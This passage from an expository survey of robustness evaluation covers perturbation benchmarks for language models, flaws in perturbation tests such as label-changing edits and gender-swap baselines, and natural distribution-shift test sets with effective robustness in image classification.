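*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) altered the questions in eight public benchmarks and ran them on GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and six open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The alterations were typing errors and other word-level damage, quotation marks, spaces or blank lines around the prompt ("padding"), added context such as a persona, and paraphrases of the question. The table shows the loss of accuracy in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks.

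| Model | Word-level damage | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Each figure is the loss under the most harmful alteration in the group, so a typical alteration does less damage. On the MMLU benchmark, typing errors alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by roughly 2%. Pairs of alterations can do far more damage, and reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy on MMLU by up to about 45%.

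Padding and word-level damage can also change which model looks best. A single alteration changed the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes swaps between almost equal models, so it is a poor measure of how much the order changed. The rank correlation with the original order, which is 1 if nothing moves, was 0.87 to 0.91 after adding spaces around punctuation or splitting words, but 0.63 to 0.67 after adding quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt.

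Romanou and colleagues also divide the variance in correctness into two parts. The first arises because some questions are harder than others, and the second because a model answers some versions of the same question correctly and others incorrectly. If a model gets a share $p_i$ of the versions of question $i$ right, the second part is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ across questions, which is half the probability that two randomly drawn versions of a question differ in correctness. The brittleness score is the second part divided by the total variance. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the two commercial ones.

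This share can mislead unless accuracy is reported with it. If a model answers 95% of the versions of every question correctly, all its variance lies between versions, so its brittleness is 100%. A model that always gets the same half of the questions right and the other half wrong has a brittleness of zero. The scores also include some randomness, because each model ran only once on each prompt.

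### Asking the same question in other words

Paraphrasing barely lowered most models' scores in the table above. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) show in *Same Question, Different Answers* that a small drop in score doesn't mean the answers are stable. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions (SimpleQA and TruthfulQA) and two sets of mathematical problems (GSM8K and MATH-500), with the usual randomness switched off.

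GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases. A paraphrase passed the filter only if it shared fewer than 80% of its words with the original, GPT-4.1-mini judged that the two asked for exactly the same information, and a separate model found that each implied the other. People who checked about 1,250 pairs agreed with the filter in 92% to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset.

Average accuracy over the wordings was always within 7.3 points of accuracy on the original. But for Qwen 3 1.7B on TruthfulQA, where both accuracies were 16.9%, the most common result across wordings differed from the original result on 23% of questions.

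Some of this inconsistency is between wrong answers and refusals to answer. For the factual questions, Faghih and colleagues labelled each response "correct", "incorrect" or "not attempted". On SimpleQA, the same small model answered 1.1% of the original questions correctly, and 0.6% when scored by majority over the wordings, yet the label changed on 21.8%. At most 1.7% of questions can have moved into or out of "correct", so nearly all the changes must be between "incorrect" and "not attempted".

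GPT-4.1 did much better on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The label changed on only 3.1% of questions, but on 15% at least two wordings had different labels. Its accuracy was 94.0% on the original wording and 93.6% by majority, but 89.7% on average over the wordings, which suggests that many of the affected questions had only a few bad wordings.

Some of those wordings were probably faulty paraphrases. When only wordings that GPT-5 also approved were kept, the share of questions whose label changed fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama 3 8B, it fell only from 13.7% to 13.1%. Faghih and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on how strict the filter is. That seems right for the weaker models, but for the strongest ones the stricter filter removed a third to a half of the measured inconsistency.

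They also report the share of questions that a model gets right in every wording and the share it gets right in at least one. They interpret the second share as "latent" knowledge, because a model is unlikely to guess a name or a number correctly. In some cases a model could answer an additional 30% of questions under some other wording. This score needs the same caution as the worst-case score, because it can only rise as the tester adds wordings, while the worst-case score can only fall.

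### Separating inconsistency from inaccuracy

A model can be scored by how often it gets every version of an item right. Thomas and Thomas examine how much of that score simply reflects the model's accuracy on individual versions. They took 50 theorems that a proof checker had verified, reworded each in up to eight ways, and asked nine models whether each statement was true. DeepSeek V3 was right about 96.4% of the statements and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 86.0%, a gap of about 10 points. The gap grew to 32 points when a model had to be right about every version of a theorem, which DeepSeek managed for 82% of the theorems and Haiku for 50%.

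To see what chance would produce, they shuffled each model's right and wrong results among all the statements, which keeps the accuracy but breaks any link between errors on the same theorem. The gap in the shuffled data was 40 points, larger than the real gap, so the difference in accuracy is enough to explain the real gap. But the models' real scores were about 9 points higher on average than their shuffled scores, because errors tend to fall on the same theorems.

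They therefore propose a conditional score, which is the share of theorems the model gets right in standard form but wrong in at least one rewording. On the 43 theorems that all nine models got right in standard form, DeepSeek V3 had the lowest rate, at 4.7%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest, at 41.9%. The same two models had the lowest and highest rates on a larger set. Sampling each answer eight times showed that nearly all of Haiku's changes from right to wrong were systematic. Most of the other models' scores were too close to rank them.

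Conditioning on the same theorems removes differences in difficulty, but not the effect of the number of versions. If errors are independent, a 9% chance of error on each of six rewordings would be enough to produce Haiku's 42%. A model can also guess the answer to a true-or-false question, so a right answer to the standard form doesn't prove that it knows the theorem.

A model that always answered "true" would look perfectly consistent, because every theorem is true. Thomas and Thomas tested for this by writing a subtly false version of each theorem, for example by dropping a necessary condition. On a set balanced between true and false statements, Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct 89% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 93%, so neither was simply answering "true". Both rejected false statements more consistently than they accepted true ones.

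The choice of rewordings also affects the ranking. When the two sides of a comparison were swapped, as in "$0 \le \sqrt{x}$" for "$\sqrt{x} \ge 0$", Sonnet was wrong in 16.7% of cases and GPT-4o in none. When a definition replaced a term, such as "has exactly two positive divisors" for "prime", GPT-4o was wrong more often, in 10% of cases against Sonnet's 6%. Some kinds of rewording have only about 25 examples, so the exact order is uncertain. Faulty paraphrases can also change rankings. Removing four from MathCheck, a published benchmark, moved GPT-4o from second place to fourth.

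### Agents and longer tasks

De Zarzà and colleagues applied eight transformations to 19 scientific problems and tested seven models on the results. One transformation left the problem unchanged, and others reordered facts, added explanation or placed the problem in a business setting. They call the models reasoning agents, although each model received only a problem and an instruction to solve it step by step. They scored each response by how similar its text was to a reference solution, and called it stable if the score changed by less than 0.05.

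Their headline finding is that larger models are less robust, but the stability rates don't support it.

| Model family | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (30B, 235B) | 79.6% | 69.7% |
| Hermes 4 (70B, 405B) | 50.7% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss (20B, 120B) | 27.0% | 64.5% |

The larger model was more stable in two of the three families, but the smaller model did better in two of three by the average size of the change in score, so the conclusion depends on the measure. A more serious problem with the measure is that a solution with one wrong number can be almost identical in wording to the correct one. The models also ran only once per problem, with randomness on, and the limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) may have cut off some longer solutions.

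In *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning*, Lyu, Ma and colleagues (2026) test models under conditions closer to the way people use agents. They turned 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent steps and ran eight models on a clean and a perturbed version of each. Some of their 13 perturbations only change terms or units. Many insert an error, such as a false premise or an inconsistent intermediate result, and the model should still reach the original answer. These perturbations test whether the model detects and corrects mistakes, which is a different ability from ignoring irrelevant wording.

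They found that an error could have no visible effect for several steps and then spread through the rest of the task. Once it had spread, it was much more likely to persist than to disappear. Models that were more accurate on the clean tasks sometimes lost more accuracy under perturbation.

### Does reasoning help?

Evidence is mixed on whether models are less sensitive to wording when they reason at length before answering. Faghih and colleagues found that reasoning improved both accuracy and consistency under paraphrase in six Qwen 3 models of different sizes. Romanou and colleagues found that it only slightly reduced the accuracy Claude Opus 4.5 lost under word-level damage, from 2.8 to 2.4 points. Thomas and Thomas found no systematic effect once they took accuracy into account.

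Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, found that typos harmed even a newer model, GPT-5.4. Its accuracy averaged about 91% over four benchmarks, with or without its thinking mode. When they replaced one letter in 10% of the words with a neighbour on the keyboard, accuracy fell by 9.3 points without thinking and 14.7 points with it.

Zhu and colleagues ran their main experiments on smaller models. Keyboard errors reduced the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B on GSM8K from 84.5% to 70.6%, and swapping adjacent letters reduced it to 56.9%. As a control, they inserted fillers such as "um", which left accuracy at 84.0%, so a longer prompt alone doesn't explain the loss. They attribute most of the loss to misspelled words being split into unusual tokens. But damaged numbers dominated the failures on GSM8K, and if an edit changed a quantity in the question, the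 original answer might no longer be correct.

### When stability says more than confidence

An answer that flips under a harmless edit to the input seems less trustworthy. Most classifiers already report a confidence, however, so measuring an answer's stability is only worthwhile if it adds information beyond that confidence. Kalita and Singh (2026) examine when it does for image classifiers in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*

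One study gave each image six mild alterations, such as a two-degree rotation or a slight blur, and computed a consistency score from how often the predicted label stayed the same and how little the model's confidence changed. It then measured how well this score separates right predictions from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. Across 16 combinations of model and dataset, AUROC on ordinary images averaged 0.819 for the consistency score and 0.876 for plain confidence. The consistency score also requires seven runs of the model per image instead of one.

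The reason lies in how a prediction flips. A classifier computes a number for each class, called a logit, and outputs the class with the highest. Let $\gamma$ be the leader's margin over the runner-up, and let $\Delta$ be the list of changes in the logits when someone alters the image. For another class to overtake, the leader's fall and the rival's rise must together cover the margin, which implies

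$$\gamma \;\le\; |\Delta_{\text{leader}}| + |\Delta_{\text{rival}}| \;\le\; \sqrt{2}\,\lVert \Delta \rVert.$$

If the top class's score exceeds another class's by a margin of 2, and a perturbation lowers the top score by 0.8 and raises the other by 0.9, the label stays the same because the margin shrinks by only 1.7. Whether the label flips therefore depends on the margin, which the original output already contains, and on how much the scores move. Stability can add information about whether a prediction is right only if the scores move more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. On ordinary images they hardly did, and among images with similar margins, the size of the movement separated right from wrong predictions with an AUROC of only 0.515.

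The consistency score can beat the margin when something has distorted the original confidence. On images with added noise, the models' average confidence exceeded their accuracy by 38 percentage points, and consistency beat the margin by 0.05 to 0.11. Blurring was the most informative alteration, probably because it removes some of the noise, so a prediction that changes after blurring is likely to have depended on the noise. On images that were already blurred, consistency did worse than the margin. When Kalita and Singh trained a detector to combine consistency with confidence, the gain on noisy images almost vanished unless the training data included labelled examples of other kinds of noise.

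Consistency also did better on adversarial images, which an attacker had changed slightly to produce a confident wrong answer. At the smallest attack strength, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, while confidence scored 0.37, worse than chance. An attacker who knows about the check can evade it by making the false prediction stable too, but fewer than 10% of attempts at the strictest version of this attack changed the prediction.

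These experiments cover only image classifiers. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tested models that answer questions about images and found that the same inputs often flip different models' answers. Of the 41 inputs that flipped GPT-5.5's answer, 31 also flipped the answer of Qwen3-VL-8B, a much smaller model. This would fit the idea that flips mostly mark inputs that are hard to decide. Huang and Zhang studied language models under pushback and found effects several times larger where the model was close to undecided, but about half of the effect in the most affected cases still came from questions on which the model had been certain.

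A stable answer can also be wrong. On a set of retinal scans, one of Kalita and Singh's classifiers kept its label under 91% of the alterations but was 63% accurate. It detected 12% of the scans with drusen, which are deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers on those scans were as stable as its other answers. Scans with drusen made up 8% of the training images and a quarter of the test images, so the model had learned to predict drusen too rarely. None of the six alterations affected that tendency.

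## Whether a perturbation changes only what it is meant to change

Several things can spoil a perturbation test. The edit may change the correct answer, or properties of the input other than the one it targets. The result may depend on how strong the edit is. The edited input may also be unlike anything the model will receive in use, or very similar to something in its training data.

### Edits that change the correct answer

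Suppose an edit is meant to preserve labels but reverses the correct answer to 5% of yes-or-no questions. A model that answers every question correctly, both before and after the edit, has a flip rate of 5%. If testers keep the old labels, they will count each flip as an error.

Edits that follow fixed rules seem to cause few unintended changes. For *EST-PRM* (2026), which tests models that grade the steps of mathematical solutions, three experts checked 500 edited solutions. Under one type of edit, "step inflation", the final answer stayed the same in 99.2% of cases, though 3.6% of the edited solutions were invalid. Removing the faulty solutions across all types of edit left 4,687 out of 5,000.

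Edits that a program finds by searching for failures are much less reliable. *TCAB* (2022) had five people judge each of 5,581 texts that attacks had altered to fool classifiers. About 81% of the texts from abuse datasets kept their original label, but only 48% to 52% of those from sentiment datasets did. A sentiment text failed even if its median rating was neutral, so not all the failures had reversed their meaning.

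*A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) compares ordinary and optimised edits. In a small human check, a paraphrasing model's ordinary outputs kept the true label in all cases. After the model was trained to fool a classifier, its paraphrases kept the label in 59% of cases, and a rival attack kept it in 50%. This is expected because an attack keeps only the edits that change the classifier's answer, and changing a text's meaning is a good way to do that. The model fooled the classifier about eight times as often as it did before this training, so on these figures it still found nearly five times as many genuine failures, though only a human check can identify them.

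Image edits can also change the correct label. According to *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities* (2020), a tester who wants large visual changes must either have people relabel the images or limit the strength of the edits and accept a few wrong labels.

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) tried to automate the relabelling. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to produce pictures of 100 ImageNet classes and then gradually add one of 14 changes, such as snow, fog or a cartoon style. In a sample with snow and cartoon changes, 2,966 unaltered images were acceptable, but only 2,110 of the altered versions still clearly showed the right class at the strongest setting. Without filtering, the test would have counted it as an error when a classifier failed to recognise an object that the image no longer clearly showed.

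Filtering out bad images can introduce its own bias. The usual filter relies on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. It removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were hard to classify, so removing them made classifiers look more robust than they were. Dünkel and colleagues' filter removed 88% of the bad images and 12% of the good ones. In a final check of 300 images, people found three that did not show their class. However, this filter also uses CLIP, along with a model called DINOv2, and the benchmark tests versions of both. The filter may favour those classifiers by keeping images that they recognise.

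### Swapping gender also changes the wording

Replacing "male" with "female" in a medical question changes both the patient's gender and the wording. Since language models are sensitive to wording, either change could cause a new answer. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 919 medical exam questions in which gender should not affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers when they swapped the gender and 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence.

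Yang and colleagues explain the problem with an idea from causal inference. A treatment is "compound" if it bundles several changes together. Every edit to a text is compound, because the tester can change the patient's gender only by changing words. The tester can also do this in many ways, such as altering the pronouns or stating the gender outright. If these versions lead to different outputs, "the effect of gender" has no single value. The assumption that they all lead to the same output is called treatment variation irrelevance, and Yang and colleagues argue that language models violate it.

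When an edit can be made in several ways, researchers can define it so narrowly that the versions no longer differ, or try many versions and check that the result is stable. Yang and colleagues instead test whether the targeted edit changes the output more than a harmless edit of the same size.

Paraphrases that alter more of a prompt change more answers. On one triage question, the flip rate rose from 6% to 14% as the share of altered tokens rose from 5% to 60%. Yang and colleagues therefore measure the share of tokens that the targeted edit changes in each prompt and have GPT-5.2 write a paraphrase that changes the same share, to within half a percentage point. If 50 attempts fail, they use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target. In one example, the gender swap changed a single token, so the paraphrase also changed one, replacing "somewhat intense ache" with "fairly intense ache".

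Each prompt then has two altered versions, and a paired test compares them. Let $P_i$ be the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers for prompt $i$, and let $P_i^{\text{swap}}$ and $P_i^{\text{para}}$ be the probabilities after the swap and after the paraphrase. The test statistic is the average of

$$\Delta_i = \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, P_i^{\text{swap}}) - \mathrm{JSD}(P_i, P_i^{\text{para}}),$$

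where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. A one-sided $t$-test checks whether the average is above zero. This detects changes that a flip rate misses, such as a fall in the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%.

Yang and colleagues applied the method to MedPerturb, a 2025 benchmark on which changes of gender and style had reportedly influenced language models more than they influenced doctors. It contains 100 descriptions of patients, each with three yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient should visit a clinic. Four edits swap the patient's gender, remove it, add uncertain phrases or add colourful language. The three questions, four edits, two Llama models and five measures of change gave 120 tests, of which only 5 were significant after correction for multiple testing. All 5 involved colourful language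 and the smaller model.

The figure of 120 overstates the breadth of the search, because the five measures describe the same outputs. Two of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model produced all five significant results. Those two also need some caution, because colourful language often lengthens a text so much that the paraphrase can't match it, and the baseline then changes the text too little. By contrast, 98% of the paraphrases for the gender edits were within the tolerance.

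A test that rarely detects an effect might be too strict, so Yang and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, they swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The models changed 87% and 96% of their answers, far more than under a paraphrase. In the second, they made the patient a year older and asked the same question. On the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect, and the fifth showed a barely significant one.

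The method also found a real bias. Yang and colleagues gave two Qwen3 models short biographies of professors and nurses and asked for each person's profession. They then fitted the regression

$$y_i^{\text{swap}} - y_i^{\text{para}} = \beta\, g_i + \varepsilon_i,$$

where $y$ is the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse", $g_i$ is $+1$ if the swap makes the person female and $-1$ if it makes them male, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the remaining noise. The estimate of $\beta$ was about $-0.5$, so making a person female multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6. This hardly ever changed an answer, because the models were usually far from undecided. For the larger model, the flip rate under the gender swap was only 0.7 percentage points higher than under the paraphrase.

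### What it means to find no difference

One objection is that a paraphrase may change the meaning. A doctor might well read "fairly intense" differently from "somewhat intense", which would give the model some reason to respond differently. Yang and colleagues accept that no rewording of a medical case is guaranteed to preserve its meaning, but they reply that a shift in meaning raises the baseline, so the targeted edit must have a larger effect to exceed it. This protects the positive findings but weakens the negative ones, because a real effect of gender might not exceed the raised baseline.

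For this reason, they say that a null result shows only that the effect is indistinguishable from the baseline, not that it is absent. But when discussing MedPerturb in more detail, they write that the gender results provide "strong evidence" that earlier findings reflect general sensitivity to prompts. That seems too strong with 100 patients per test. Even with 919 questions, the p-value of 0.27 for the difference between 14.9% and 14.1% implies a margin of error of roughly 2.6 percentage points either way. A 70-billion-parameter model did show a significant difference on the same questions, changing 7.4% of its answers under the gender swap and 6.0% under the paraphrase.

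A null result also doesn't show that the model ignores gender. The smaller model still gave a different answer to about one question in seven when the patient's gender changed, which is a problem for those patients even if a new adjective might have had the same effect. The baseline shows whether gender matters more than wording, but a hospital may also want to know whether gender matters at all. A model whose answers change with both gender and wording is arguably worse than one whose answers change only with gender.

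The most serious difficulty is that a test that measures only the amount of change may miss a bias, because random changes can be as large as biased ones. Yang and colleagues' regression accounts for the direction of change, but they didn't use it when they reanalysed DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decisions about people, such as whether to approve a request. On the larger Llama model, describing the person as Black instead of White raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7. None of the 14 demographic comparisons differed significantly from paraphrasing. But all the tests in this analysis measured only the amount of change. Paraphrases that pushed the log-odds up in some scenarios and down in others could therefore match the demographic edits without having any consistent effect.

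Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, provide evidence that a perturbation can change more than it is meant to. They gave language models 9,346 emergency cases and asked for an urgency level, then swapped each patient's gender and first name. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer in 12.0% of pairs. It changed its answer in a similar share, 9.9%, when they replaced only the name with another of the same gender. In the gender swap, however, the female version received the less urgent level 2.15 times as often as the male version. Among patients with chest pain, 91 changes disadvantaged the woman and 10 the man. The same-gender name swap showed no such imbalance, with a ratio of 1.02.

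In another condition, they removed the name, age and gender from every case, which should have made the two versions of each pair identical. DeepSeek still gave different answers in 11.9% of pairs, with a ratio of 1.00. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore explain nearly the whole flip rate in the gender swap, but the changes in that swap lean heavily against women, which a test comparing only flip rates would have missed.

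A perturbation can shift scores consistently in one direction and still have only a small effect. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) examines language models that answer surveys as imaginary people, and compares two measures of the effect of changing one detail, such as gender. The first shows whether the shift is systematic, by dividing the average shift by its standard deviation across the simulated respondents. The second shows whether the shift is big enough to matter, by dividing the average shift by the spread of scores among real people. If scores rise by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the first measure gives 2, which seems very large. If the spread among real people is 1, the second gives only 0.1.

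### How strong the change should be

The tester must choose a strength for most perturbations. The table combines three results from CNS-Bench. People judged whether the change was clearly visible in a sample of images. The share of images still clearly in their class comes from the unfiltered snow and cartoon sample. The last three columns show the accuracy of three classifiers on the filtered images, averaged over all 14 changes.

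| Strength | Change clearly visible | Still clearly in class | ConvNeXt-B | ResNet-50 | CLIP ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 100% | 93% | 91% | 87% |
| 1 | 24% | 98% | 92% | 89% | 87% |
| 1.5 | 49% | 92% | 89% | 85% | 86% |
| 2 | 76% | 84% | 85% | 80% | 85% |
| 2.5 | 84% | 71% | 79% | 72% | 82% |

The CLIP classifier comes last of the three on unaltered images and first at the strongest setting, although the filter may have helped it. ConvNeXt stays ahead of ResNet-50 throughout, so the choice of strength affects only the comparisons with CLIP.

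Dünkel and colleagues also found that models' rankings can change with the strength of a single type of alteration. Under a painting style, a standard vision transformer lost less accuracy than the other models at low strength but more at high strength. Under a cartoon style, the order stayed the same. They found reversals too when they used ImageNet-C's method to vary the contrast of ordinary photographs, so the image generator isn't the only cause.

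They recommend reporting accuracy at several strengths and propose a further measure, the failure point. For an image of class $c$, this is the lowest strength at which the classifier $f$ gets the altered image $X(s)$ wrong:

$$s^* = \min\{s : f(X(s)) \neq c\}.$$

Failures accumulated gradually as the snow edit grew stronger, whereas many failures with the cartoon style occurred at a strength of around 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that classifiers may have begun to output "comic book", which is itself an ImageNet class. That answer would be defensible, since a stronger edit can make a second label correct while the original label still applies.

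A full curve does not show which part of it matters. A tester who knew how often each strength occurs in use could weight the accuracies accordingly, as with slices, but the scale of an image generator has no natural unit. Dünkel and colleagues compared their generated weather images with real photographs from the OOD-CV dataset. A ResNet-50 classifier trained for the purpose was about 95% accurate on the generated images up to a strength of 1.5, but 68.4% accurate on the real weather photographs. They attribute much of the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as low image quality and partly hidden objects, so it is hard to say which setting corresponds to a normal snowy day.

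### When the change happens

For a robot, the timing of a change matters too. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tests programs that control a simulated robot arm in tasks such as putting a tin of soup in a basket. It includes 22 kinds of change made before the task begins and 20 made while the robot is working. The researchers reviewed all 1,648 altered tasks in six rounds to check that they still made sense and were physically possible.

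Some changes can be made either before a task starts or during it, and the results can differ greatly. One program, LingBot-VA, succeeded 56.7% of the time when the object's destination was moved before the start, but 29.2% when it was moved during the task. Camera changes had the opposite effect, with success rates of 6.3% when they were made before the start and 60.8% when they were made during the task. Plausibly, moving the destination late disrupts a motion already under way, while changing the camera late leaves the robot with a normal view for part of the task. The early and late versions of a change may also differ in strength, so timing may not explain the whole difference.

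Combining changes can also produce results that wouldn't be expected from their separate effects. A program called $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 70.0% of the time under one change and 92.5% under another. If the two caused failures independently, it should have succeeded about 65% of the time under both, but it succeeded only 12.5% of the time. Four other programs scored between 9.2% and 12.9% on the same combination. The benchmark has only eight evaluation tasks, and a program that always completed one of them and never the other seven would score 12.5%. The combination may have made some of the tasks nearly impossible, which is worth checking.

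### Artificial inputs and familiar ones

An edit can preserve the correct answer and still produce an input that nobody would encounter. Young and Matthews excluded 22 cases, such as pregnancies and prostate complaints, because swapping the gender would have made them implausible. Other artificial features are harder to notice. Before adding any snow or fog, Dünkel and colleagues found that a ResNet-50 classifier was 68% accurate on images from the standard generator and 74% accurate on images from a generator adjusted to match ImageNet more closely. Because the generator's style affects the classifier, a generated snowy image should be compared with a generated image without snow, not with a photograph.

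Template sentences can similarly exaggerate an effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) measures the separation between a language model's internal representations of two demographic groups, in standardised units. In Qwen2.5-7B, the separation by gender was 8.3 with pairs of sentences built from templates and 2.8 with natural paraphrases of such pairs. The groups remained almost perfectly distinguishable with the paraphrases, so the templates exaggerated a separation that exists without them.

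The opposite problem arises when a model has already been trained on the kind of edit being tested. Developers often add altered examples to the training data, a technique called augmentation, and a model may then do well on a perturbation test because it has learned to handle those particular alterations. LIBERO-Pro2.0 gave $\pi_{0.5}$ extra training on eight tasks with five kinds of change, using ten demonstrations per task. On other tasks with the same kinds of change, the model's average success rate rose from 47.9% to 70.1%. With an obstacle in the robot's path, it rose from 19.8% to 96.3%, but with camera changes it rose only from 8.1% to 20.8%.

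Improvement on one set of perturbations may not carry over to another. OpenVLA-OFT+ is a robot program with extra training on LIBERO-Plus, an earlier perturbation benchmark. On LIBERO-Pro2.0, it averaged 59.2% under changes made before the task and 63.8% under changes made during it. A version trained only on the original tasks scored nearly the same, at 59.3% and 64.3%.

Training on perturbed images can still help when real data contain the same kind of change. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 classifier on a mixture of their generated images and ordinary ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a collection of real drawings, sculptures and other renditions, rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by about two points. But they had chosen eight of their 14 changes with ImageNet-R in mind. A developer can check whether a model has learned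 anything more general by leaving one kind of perturbation out of training and testing on it.

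## Testing on newly collected data from a different distribution

A new-data test avoids artificial inputs, because the examples come unedited from another place or time, or from another way of collecting data.

### How researchers build the test sets

Some researchers repeat the original data collection as closely as they can. ImageNet's creators had searched for images on sites such as Flickr and kept those that most annotators matched to the label. Recht and colleagues, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), followed the same steps to build a new test set, ImageNetV2. They collected candidates from Flickr, showed them to paid annotators and recorded each image's "selection frequency", the share of annotators who accepted the label. For each class they picked ten images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original test set. Models were 11 to 14 percentage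 points less accurate on the new images, and 3 to 15 points less accurate on a similar replication of CIFAR-10, a set of very small images.

Other researchers deliberately vary how objects appear in the photos. For ObjectNet, also from 2019, people photographed household objects in their own homes, following instructions about the background, camera angle and object rotation. This breaks the usual link between an object and its surroundings. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet, so researchers can test an ImageNet classifier on those classes without retraining it.

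A third approach tests models on naturally occurring differences between sources of data. *WILDS*, a collection of ten datasets that Koh and colleagues published in 2021, holds out whole hospitals, camera locations, regions or years for testing. In its tumour-detection task, for example, a model is trained on tissue images from some hospitals and tested on images from a hospital not in its training data. On all ten datasets, models trained in the standard way did substantially worse on the new distribution than on the training distribution.

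The main strength of these tests is that they capture real changes that occur together. A new hospital has different scanners, staff and patients, and perhaps a different rule for labelling. A perturbation test usually changes one or two things at a time, and the robot experiments above showed that combined changes can harm performance far more than we would expect from their separate effects.

New data can also contain changes that nobody thought to simulate. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2026) found in *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* that respiratory failure was less closely associated with COVID-19 hospitalisation after the Omicron variant appeared. Editing old patient records wouldn't have revealed this, because the change was in the relation between the records and the outcome.

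Data from one new hospital sample only one hospital, however many images they include. The tumour-detection data include over 100,000 images from each of two new hospitals, enough to measure accuracy at either very precisely, but neither measurement is a reliable guide to accuracy at a third.

### Effective robustness

A model that is better at a task in general will usually do better on new data too, so high accuracy on that data isn't necessarily a sign of robustness. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of one model that falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but it loses 14 points while the first loses only 5.

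They propose comparing each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Let $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ its accuracy on the shifted one. Let $\beta(x)$ be the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with standard accuracy $x$ typically reach. The model's effective robustness is

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big).$$

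Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test typically score 67% on the shifted one, and those that score 90% typically score 79%. A model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one then has an effective robustness of $75 - 67 = +8$ points, and a model that scores 90% and 76% has an effective robustness of $76 - 79 = -3$ points.

Comparing the two accuracy losses alone would be less informative. In these invented figures, an ordinary model's loss shrinks from 13 points to 11 as its standard accuracy rises, without any special robustness. Similarly, on ImageNetV2, each point gained on the original test goes with more than one point gained on the new test.

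A poor model can have high effective robustness, so Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that a training method produces. For example, they tested models trained on adversarial images on short runs of similar video frames, counting only the frame in each run that was worst for the classifier. On one such dataset, the models' effective robustness averaged +6.7 points, but their relative robustness averaged −8.5. The models lost less accuracy than expected for their starting accuracy, but they started from a lower accuracy.

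Most methods meant to make models robust brought little or no effective robustness on these natural datasets. The main exceptions were some models trained on much more data. On newly collected images, the accurate models that stood out were about 1 to 2 points above the baseline, but one model trained on 300 million images was slightly below it. The gain could be larger on the video tests that counted only the worst frame, where one accurate model was 2.4 points above the baseline on one dataset and 7.4 points on the other.

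### The near-linear trend

The baseline $\beta$ is useful because the two accuracies follow a regular pattern. Taori and colleagues fitted a straight line to 78 ordinary ImageNet models after transforming each accuracy $a$ to $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. The fit had an $r^2$ of 1.00 for ImageNetV2 and 0.95 for ObjectNet, where 1 means that every model lies exactly on the line. The fit was looser, with an $r^2$ of 0.83, for one small set of video frames whose categories didn't match ImageNet's well.

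Researchers call this pattern "accuracy on the line". Where it holds, a developer can choose the model with the best standard test score and expect it to be among the best on the new data. Some have also concluded that harmful spurious correlations must be rare, since relying on them should raise a model's score on the standard test and lower it on the new data.

The X-ray example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose that the scanner alone predicts the right diagnosis for 90% of patients at the first hospital, and the lungs for 80%. Developers train many models, each of which goes by the scanner for a share $w$ of patients, chosen at random, and by the lungs for the rest. If the scanner is right for $q$% of patients at a new hospital, the accuracies (in percent) are

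$$\mathrm{acc}_1 = 80 + 10w, \qquad \mathrm{acc}_2 = 80 + (q - 80)\,w.$$

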